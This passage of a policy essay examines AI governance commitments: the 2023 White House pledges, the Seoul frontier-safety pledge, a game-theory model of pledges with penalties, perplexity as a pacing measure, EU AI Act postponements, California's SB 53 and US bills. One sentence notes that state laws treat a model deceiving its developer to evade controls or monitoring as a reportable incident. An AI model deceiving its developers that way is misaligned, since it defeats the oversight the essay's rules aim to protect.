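In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the Biden administration's request. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, on research into social risks and on using AI for problems such as cancer, were much looser.

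The closest thing to a trigger was the clause defining which models the commitments covered. For the first seven companies, these were only models more powerful than any then released, such as GPT-4. A signatory whose models were weaker than GPT-4 therefore had no obligations until it built a model more powerful than any of those. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

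The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's wording. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each question if a document showed that the company had done what the question described. They ignored leaks and press reports.

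The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero in that category, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

That result is less damning than it looks. A company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights, and only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. Some of the 11 mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The method can also overstate a company's compliance, because the company's own account of a programme is enough to earn the point, whether the programme is thin or thorough.

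A bigger problem is that the scores don't measure whether signing changed anything. The six best performers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all were among the first seven to sign. They are also large companies that might have done most of these things anyway. Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing each company's conduct before and after signing, or comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months later that would help show what they changed.

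### The Seoul commitments

The pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 was much closer to an if-then commitment. The signatories included most of the big American developers, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

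This pledge is as strong as anything in Anthropic's first policy. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it publicly explained the change. A company could keep the pledge by choosing a threshold its models were unlikely to reach.

Anthropic had signed the Seoul text when it dropped its own implied pause in February 2026. Whether it also broke the joint promise can be defended either way, because the text rules out developing a model whose risks are too high but also lets companies' approaches evolve. The text includes no procedure for settling the question and no penalty for breaking the promise.

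The Seoul pledge probably led more companies to publish frameworks of this kind. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before Seoul, and twelve companies had by late 2025. New laws in Europe and California also encouraged companies to publish, so the pledge was not the only cause of the increase. At least three signatories had still not published a framework that qualified.

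Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Low marks were to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of the twelve documents on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent against a median of 20, even though measures such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor don't require any new science.

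The frameworks were vague about the most important Seoul promise. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a written commitment.

This audit covers only what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A company can ignore an excellent framework, or it can take precautions that its framework doesn't clearly require. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both suspended some training without a written rule that clearly required it, and a score based on documents would not have counted that.

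There is little sign yet that AI companies keep joint promises better than individual ones. The clearest cases of a promise changing what an AI company did are Anthropic's work on classifiers and OpenAI's treatment of Astra, and both came from policies the companies wrote for themselves. But the White House and Seoul pledges are a poor test of whether joint promises work better, because they had neither mutual conditions nor penalties.

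### A model of a pledge with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a joint pledge that has both. Two companies race to complete W steps of development and win a prize B, which they share if they finish together. At each step, a careful company pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a reckless one skips them and moves at speed s. If a reckless company wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

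In their main example the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps and s is 1.5. The prize is then worth 100 per step to a careful winner and 150 to a reckless one, which finishes in two-thirds of the time. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and ignore the small income and costs along the way. Each company can then expect the following per step (A's figure comes first):

| | B careful | B reckless |
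|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| **A reckless** | 75, 0 | 37.5, 37.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. In the model, private and common interests conflict when the chance of disaster lies between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

or between 33 and 78 per cent in this example. Above that range careful conduct spreads without any pledge. Below it the model counts recklessness as better for everyone, since the faster prize outweighs the risk. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, two reckless companies get 0.8 × 75 = 60 each, against 50 each if both are careful.

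Han and colleagues then let the companies make a pact before the race. The pact takes effect only if both agree. A company that refuses is free to be reckless, but if a company signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. Over much of the range where the interests conflict, the strategy that spreads is to sign, be careful if the other company signs too, be reckless if it doesn't, and punish cheats.

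How well this works depends on how much punishing the cheat slows the partner. In the example, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If delivering it cuts the partner's speed from 1 to 0.7, the partner stays ahead. If the partner's speed falls to 0 instead, some cheats survive in the model.

An institution outside the race can punish cheats without slowing itself down, but its penalty also has to be large enough. If the penalty reduces a cheat's speed by only 0.5, the cheat is still as fast as a careful company and saves the cost of the precautions. Careful conduct then spreads less well than it does under a larger penalty.

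The model has simplifications that matter for AI:

- Disaster costs a reckless company its own winnings and harms nobody else. This is why the model treats a 20 per cent chance of disaster as acceptable and leaves companies that refuse the pact alone. If the disaster could kill people outside the race, that conclusion would no longer follow.
- Partners and institutions can always tell who was reckless. AI companies know much less about each other's unreleased models.
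- Companies learn by copying whichever strategies have done well across many encounters, but the race to automate AI research may happen only once.

Han and colleagues use the model to argue against punishing all risk-taking, because blanket penalties can also deter risks that are worth taking in the model. The first simplification makes that argument weak for frontier AI. The finding about penalties is more useful. Companies that signed the White House or Seoul text faced no set penalty for ignoring it, so the model gives no reason to expect either pledge to hold.

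### Asking for a way to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that the world lacks these tools and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

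They did not promise to slow down, or even ask for a slowdown yet. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

The next joint pledge, also voluntary, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September. It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little unfair, since the accord includes external audits, which the 2023 pledge lacked. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering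 whether to give the accord legal force.

### Perplexity as a common measure

A shared limit needs a number that means the same thing at every company. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In practice OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity:

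log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that always gives the right token a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69, and one that gives it 80 per cent scores 0.22, so lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. A model that gave every correct token a chance of about 37 per cent would get the same score.

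Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later training mainly harnesses it. Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage because it helped competitors see where the company stood. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power here, because those limits miss such gains, while perplexity should pick up the ones made in pretraining. The researcher was still unsure whether perplexity was the right measure for controlling the pace.

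The score describes a model after pretraining, so it doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, tools, or more computing power when it answers. It also doesn't show what level is dangerous. Pachocki can match past scores with the abilities that came with them, but nobody knows which abilities the next drop in the score will bring.

A perplexity limit would also give a company close to it a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it was. If the company knew that the test used source code, it could leave some code out of pretraining and add it later. Competitors also can't run the test on OpenAI's private code. A shared version would need an outsider to hold a varied set of secret texts and check that each company submitted its real model.

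### The essay of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also argue that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

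The second principle is a strict if-then commitment, since the developer has to prove its case before going ahead. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says the essay leaves out most of what would make the commitment work. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the measure and think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

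*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the second principle, but reasonable on the first. A limit that loosens as confidence grows will not restrain a company much if the company judges its own confidence.

The best candidate for a checker so far is an outside evaluator working inside the company, as at Anthropic. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator at each company could run the same tests on every new model and report the results. Nobody has an equally good candidate for the enforcer. Companies have few lawful ways to slow down a rival that cheats, and no institution is appointed to do it under the pledges they have signed.

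### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a concern for safety doesn't automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

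Amodei wrote in a September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said there was no need to wait for a waiver before doing safety work. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

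Even if the suit fails, it may make companies more careful about what they say to each other. Antitrust law leaves them much freer to act separately, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. A promise to hold back if the others do is legally riskier, because it can look like an offer to make a deal. That kind of promise also works in the two-company game and in Han and colleagues' model, so antitrust law creates the most difficulty for the pledges that companies are most likely to keep.

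Critics of a waiver worry about who would benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A company in the lead has a commercial interest in rules that slow everyone down. That is a good reason to keep any waiver narrow and to have someone outside the industry monitor its use, though it doesn't make Amodei's safety argument wrong.

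If the government set the limit by law, companies would not need to agree on it among themselves, and the law could also name a verifier and set a penalty. In his November essay, Amodei outlined such legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

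## Laws that bind in advance: European deadlines and American rules

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and scheduled the Act's duties to start in stages over the next three years. This is a precommitment with fixed dates, like the schedule for the American pension age. The EU kept its dates for general-purpose AI models, but in July 2026 it postponed the main duties on "high-risk" systems, nine days before the first of them were due to start.

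| Duties | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

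### Duties that started on time

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Any company that puts one on the EU market has to document it. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model falls under these stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model doesn't pose serious risks.

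The Commission can change that number without a new law. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The number can therefore be updated even if lawmakers do nothing, unlike an ordinary law.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the July amendments did not suspend or delay the duties.

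These duties were easier to start on time than the high-risk ones. They applied to few companies and had a single enforcer. In July 2025, independent experts had finished a code of practice that explained how to comply. The duties had also been in force for nearly a year when the EU amended the Act, so a delay would have meant cancelling work that companies were already doing.

### What the EU postponed, and why

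The high-risk duties apply to far more companies, and mostly to uses of AI that can seriously affect someone's life, such as sorting job applications. Companies have to manage risks, keep records, let people oversee the system and make sure it is accurate enough. The Act states these aims broadly, and technical standards were supposed to turn them into checks an engineer could carry out. A company that followed the standards could presume it was complying with the law.

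Lawmakers cited late standards as one reason for the delay introduced by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act. The Commission's guidance and fallback specifications were also late, and national governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even after August 2026, each country could begin enforcement only once its government had set up the responsible authority.

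These are reasonable grounds, but most of the blame lies with public bodies and the standards organisations working at their request. Companies could hardly meet a deadline that depended on work that officials hadn't finished on time. The Act could have made the officials' deadlines firmer, for instance by stating what would count as compliance if the standards weren't ready.

The Commission had first proposed a trigger. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that duties for the listed uses would have started 6 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and duties for products 12 months after. The dates that are now law were the latest possible start dates under that proposal. If the Commission had confirmed this on 1 March 2027, the duties on hiring software would have started on 1 September, three months earlier than they now will.

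Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, and the Commission can't delay the duties by withholding its confirmation. But the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready early. The law directs the Commission to have the supporting material in place "in due time", but doesn't otherwise specify what happens if the standards are late again. Another postponement in late 2027 is quite possible.

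The delay will exempt some systems from the duties altogether. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the old dates, a hiring tool first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply. Under the new ones, its maker can keep selling it indefinitely without complying, as long as the design stays much the same. Many exemptions may not last long because software changes often, and public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030 regardless. Still, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.

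Lawmakers acted much faster on a harm that people could already see. The same regulation, signed on 8 July, bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than five months later.

### Safety frameworks with legal force

American states have mostly left the choice of safeguards to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws of this kind, which require a developer to publish a safety framework and put it into practice.

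SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company must follow the framework it publishes. Comparing the law with the six parts of an if-then commitment from the first section shows how much it leaves to the company.

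| Part | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company sets its own thresholds |
| Test | The company chooses it and describes it |
| Measure | The company chooses its own safeguards |
| Deadline | The company must review its safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| Enforcer | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Escape clause | The company can change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |

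The law therefore holds a company to the current version of a promise that the company itself writes and can change. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of the framework SB 53 requires, the law would still have let the company drop it in February 2026, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons. Anthropic had made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treated as voluntary, and had written a separate compliance framework for California.

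In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Before SB 53, this would have been only an argument about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but the attorney general can now take it to court. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework, and the law gives it little reason to write a precise one.

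California's fines are also small, at most $1 million for one violation. The European maximum is 3 per cent of annual turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. A company that stood to earn hundreds of millions from an early release would not delay it to avoid a $1 million fine, although it might fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

New York's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. New York's legislature originally also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban before it applied, leaving New York's law much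 like California's.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. Critics want governments to set the standards that SB 53 leaves to companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. They also argued that the public can't tell whether companies follow even their own commitments.

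The EU has found a middle way, in which a company proposes the promise but can't revise it by publishing a new version. When the EU's AI Office is investigating a company's AI system that is built on the company's own model, the company can offer commitments, and the office can make them legally binding. A company that breaks them faces fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover until it complies. The office can reopen the case if the facts change materially. The AI Act contains a similar power over the models themselves. But the regulator usually needs a reason to intervene first, so the promise may come after the danger.

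### The case for laws that tighten by themselves

Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, argue that the US Congress should not count on being able to start with a weak law and strengthen it later. They studied laws meant to prevent financial crises, which resemble AI disasters in that nobody knows when they will come or how bad they will be. Such laws impose immediate costs on a few large firms that can afford lobbyists. The benefits are spread across the public, arrive years later and are hard to trace to any particular vote, so a politician facing re-election gains little by supporting these laws.

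The laws that do pass tend to weaken. Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, then loosened it in 2018 for all but the very largest banks, after medium-sized banks lobbied heavily. Agencies may also leave their powers unused, courts may narrow those powers, and the industry may move to activities the law doesn't cover. Gould and Van Loo therefore advise Congress to write each law assuming that later Congresses will do too little.

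One of their remedies is the automatic trigger. The 2010 law told regulators to "seek to" make banks hold more capital in good times and less in bad times. Gould and Van Loo would have preferred a formula that left no room for discretion. As an invented example, the requirement might be 8 per cent of a bank's assets plus half a point for each point by which national lending grows faster than 5 per cent a year. If lending grew by 9 per cent, banks would need

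8 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 10 per cent

and no regulator would have to tell them so in the middle of a boom. Congress came closer to this in 1991, when it passed a law that automatically limits the growth of banks whose capital has fallen too low.

A trigger can also help a law pass. Members of Congress who disagree about whether AI will destroy many jobs might still agree on what to do if unemployment rises above a set level. Gould and Van Loo also recommend "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule for some years so that an industry can adapt and has less reason to fight it. The AI Act's start dates work this way, but their recent history shows that the industry can still fight a rule as its date approaches.

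Default rules would have suited the EU's problem with late standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly missed deadlines for rules on hazardous waste, partly because industry delayed it with lawsuits. Congress responded by setting a strict rule (the "soft hammer") that would take effect if the agency missed a deadline, and an even stricter one (the "hard hammer") that would follow if it missed a final deadline. Delay now hurt the companies that had been causing it. The lawsuits declined, and the agency met its deadlines.

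The hammer provisions worked because Congress left them in place. The EU's high-risk duties would also have applied without the standards, a fairly tough default, but lawmakers postponed the duties. A default rule puts pressure on an agency and an industry, but the legislature that wrote it can still change it.

Gould and Van Loo admit that a badly designed trigger could demand too much or too little. They worry less about it demanding too much, because Congress finds it easier to weaken a strict rule than to strengthen a lax one. Consistent with this, Congress blocked the cuts in doctors' fees under Medicare's formula. But Congress can weaken a good rule just as easily, so their argument supports starting with a stricter rule than seems necessary more than it supports trusting that rule to last.

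### What could the trigger be?

*Adaptive AI Laws*, by Penn State law professor Martin Skladany, applies the idea directly to AI. Skladany calls the companies' if-then commitments promising but insufficient, because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide for everyone else what is safe enough. Skladany wants legislatures to pass conditional rules now. A law might require models to show more of their reasoning as they become more capable, or restrict who can use medical research models as these get better at designing dangerous organisms. Beyond some point, it might also forbid connecting such models to robots that can make the organisms.

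Some of these rules would work as sliding scales. Under a single threshold, a company just below it has no extra duties and a company just above it has all of them, so companies have a strong reason to stay below it or appear to. A sliding scale adds a little more duty for each gain in capability, so companies gain less by cheating at any one point. But it needs a measure of capability that works across the whole range, and Skladany mostly leaves open which one to use. Skladany also promises companies stable rules while stressing that legislators could always change them. Both can be true to some extent, but people can rely less on rules that are easier to change.

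The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has suggested that some duties start only once AI tools can do the compliance work for less than a set price. Suppose a safety report costs $2 million to produce, the law sets the limit at $200,000, and better tools halve the cost every year. The duty would start after four years, when the cost reaches $125,000. If the cost halved every six months, the duty would start after two years.

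A trigger based on compliance costs answers the complaint that early rules overload an industry with paperwork, and it takes advantage of the way AI progress lowers those costs. It also gives companies a reason to exaggerate their costs, so someone else would have to measure them. The bigger limitation is that the trigger depends on the cost of a safeguard, not on the danger. A model might help someone build a weapon long before protection against that becomes cheap. A cost trigger therefore suits documentation and routine audits much better than it suits measures against catastrophe.

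### Building capacity before fixing measures

*Radical Optionality* takes the rival view and favours building the government's capacity to understand and respond to AI over fixing particular measures early. This is attractive when nobody knows which danger will come first, because a rule written for the wrong danger wastes money and political goodwill, whereas expert staff and access to company information are useful whatever happens.

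Automatic rules also depend on capacity, since someone has to measure whether the condition holds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to test models before release. The requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If 20 new models a year needed testing and CAISI could test only 12, the government would have to hold back the other eight or allow their release without testing, and companies would press hard for release.

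The main disagreement is over whether a capable government would act in time. Gould and Van Loo also want stronger agencies, funded by industry fees that Congress need not renew each year, but they think capacity alone is not enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could have required banks to hold more capital but did not. Congress had met the same problem in the 1860s. It first authorized bank examinations without requiring them, and within a year it required two a year for each bank.

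A legislature can combine the two approaches by paying for inspectors now and requiring them to inspect. The harder choice is whether to write costly measures, such as a halt to training, into law now or leave them to officials' later discretion. I think the record of inaction that Gould and Van Loo describe is a good reason to write in at least a minimum, though their evidence comes mostly from American finance, and another legislature might do better.

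### Three bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws that bind AI companies in advance, but it has been slow to pass any frontier AI law of its own. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. The first big federal proposal, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, might have loosened existing rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

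That danger has receded for now. The June draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. She has since revised it, and he is not formally backing the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

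| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Tests before internal use or release, with binding government standards |
| What the government can do | Block dangerous models | Refuse approval | Block release and limit the pace of development |

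The bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, keeps a model unreleased until someone approves it, whereas a power to block lets the release go ahead unless an official steps in. Requiring approval is safer when the regulator is unsure, but it delays harmless models if the regulator is understaffed. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would make the practice harder for a later president to abandon.

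Schiff argued in September for putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites social media as an earlier case in which Congress failed to act and companies regulated themselves.

SAFE AI, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of AI progress. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company could have to pay even if the regulator missed the danger.

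As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these powers are mostly discretionary. A planned release or internal use triggers testing, but officials then decide whether the model is too dangerous, and no capability threshold obliges them to stop it. In this respect the bills are closer to *Radical Optionality* than to Gould and Van Loo's formulas. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who could block a release under SAFE AI, so how strictly the law is applied could change with each administration.

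The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of SAFE AI would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The delay is short compared with those in the pension reforms, which often allowed a decade or more, but it is long in AI, where Anthropic rewrote its safety policy five times in the 18 months between May 2025 and November 2026. The government does need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU's experience shows the risk of a duty coming due before the preparations are finished. But some of SAFE AI's duties might need less preparation, and a staged start like the AI Act's would let those apply sooner.

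The White House can move faster. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A future president can drop that demand as quickly as this one made it, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in both chambers. FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. SAFE AI is still a draft, and if the new Congress passed it in its first month, most of the bill's rules would start in July 2028.

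## What held and what was reversed: the cases compared

Pension laws, budget rules and AI companies' promises differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why some lasted and others didn't. The table compares the main cases. "Rivals" are the competitors of whoever has to keep the commitment, meaning other companies for an AI developer and other political parties for a government.

| Commitment | Trigger | If nobody acts | Who pays, and when | Who can reverse it, and at what price | Do rivals gain if it is kept? | Outcome |
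|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save More Tomorrow | Pay rise | Saving rises | The saver, at each rise | The saver, free | No | 80% still in after four rises |
| Default escalation | Set date | Saving rises | The worker, on that date | The worker, with a little effort | No | 40% accepted the first increase |
| Binding savings plan, Philippines | Payment due | The saver falls behind and pays a penalty | The saver, every week or two | The saver, for the penalty | No | 55% defaulted |
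| British pension contributions | Set dates | Contributions rise | Workers and employers, after 10 years | Government and parliament, by changing the law | No | Kept, six months late |
| US pension age | Year of birth | The age rises | Younger workers, after 17 years | Both chambers and usually the president | Little, as both parties passed it | Unchanged |
| Polish pension age | Set dates | The age rises | People near retirement, within months | A new majority, by ordinary law | Yes, the opposition | Repealed |
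| Swedish balance ratio | Ratio below 1 | Pensions grow more slowly | Pensioners and workers, after two years | Parliament, by breaking a five-party deal | Little, while the deal holds | Kept, but softened |
| German sustainability factor | More pensioners per contributor | Pension increases shrink | Pensioners, every July | Parliament, at a cost to the budget | Yes, parties that attack the cuts | Overridden for long periods |
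| Medicare doctors' fees | Spending above target | Fees fall | Doctors, the next year | Congress, in return for a bigger cut later | Little | One cut, then repeated postponement |
| Gramm–Rudman–Hollings | Deficit above target | Spending falls | Most programmes, the same year | Congress, by ordinary law | Little | Targets moved, then replaced |
| Pandemic bonds | Several outbreak conditions | Investors keep their money | Investors, once an outbreak qualifies | Nobody, without investors' consent | No | Kept, with nothing for Ebola |
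| Anthropic's pause | Model too capable for its safeguards | Training continues | Anthropic, at once | Anthropic and its board, for some lost trust | Yes, competitors | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Critical capability | Training continues | OpenAI, at once | OpenAI's leaders, for bad publicity | Yes, competitors | Safeguards tightened, long halt untested |
| Seoul pledge | Each company's own threshold | Development continues | The company, at once | The company, by explaining the change | Yes, competitors | Most published frameworks, halt untested |
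| EU high-risk duties | Set dates | Duties start | Companies, after two years | EU lawmakers, by ordinary law | Little, as all sellers must comply | First duties postponed 16 months |

Fifteen cases are enough to show where a popular explanation doesn't fit, but not to establish what makes a commitment last, particularly because people write more about rules that fail than about rules that work.

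### What might make a commitment last

Taking contributions from a future gain clearly helps people save. Save More Tomorrow takes them from pay rises, and Britain raised pension contributions in the same month as a tax cut. But Germany's sustainability factor also takes only part of future pension increases, and governments have overridden it. Anthropic's promise to pause applied to models it had not yet built, and it didn't last either. People accept a sacrifice more easily when it is far off, but they may change their minds as it gets closer.

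Small steps have a similar record. Italy's pension adjustment, made every ten years, grew too large to apply on time, but Poland raised its pension age in small steps and still reversed the increase. Eurofound's *Retirement age raised despite trade union opposition* cites an April 2012 poll, taken before the increases began, in which 79 per cent of Poles opposed the change for men and 86 per cent for women. Slovakia tied its pension age to life expectancy, which also produces small steps, and abolished the link after three years. Voters in both countries seem to have cared more about how far the age would rise than how fast.

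Automatic defaults are powerful when the people they affect are busy or unsure. Automatic enrolment raised participation at one American company from 37 to 86 per cent. Medicare's fee cuts were also automatic, but Congress passed 17 laws to postpone them. A new employee loses little by keeping the default, while a doctor facing a 20 per cent cut has a strong reason to call a member of Congress. *Privileging Policy Change?* (Weaver, 2016) points out that automatic rules appeal to politicians because they can avoid blame for a cut, but that this works only if they can avoid intervening when the cut comes.

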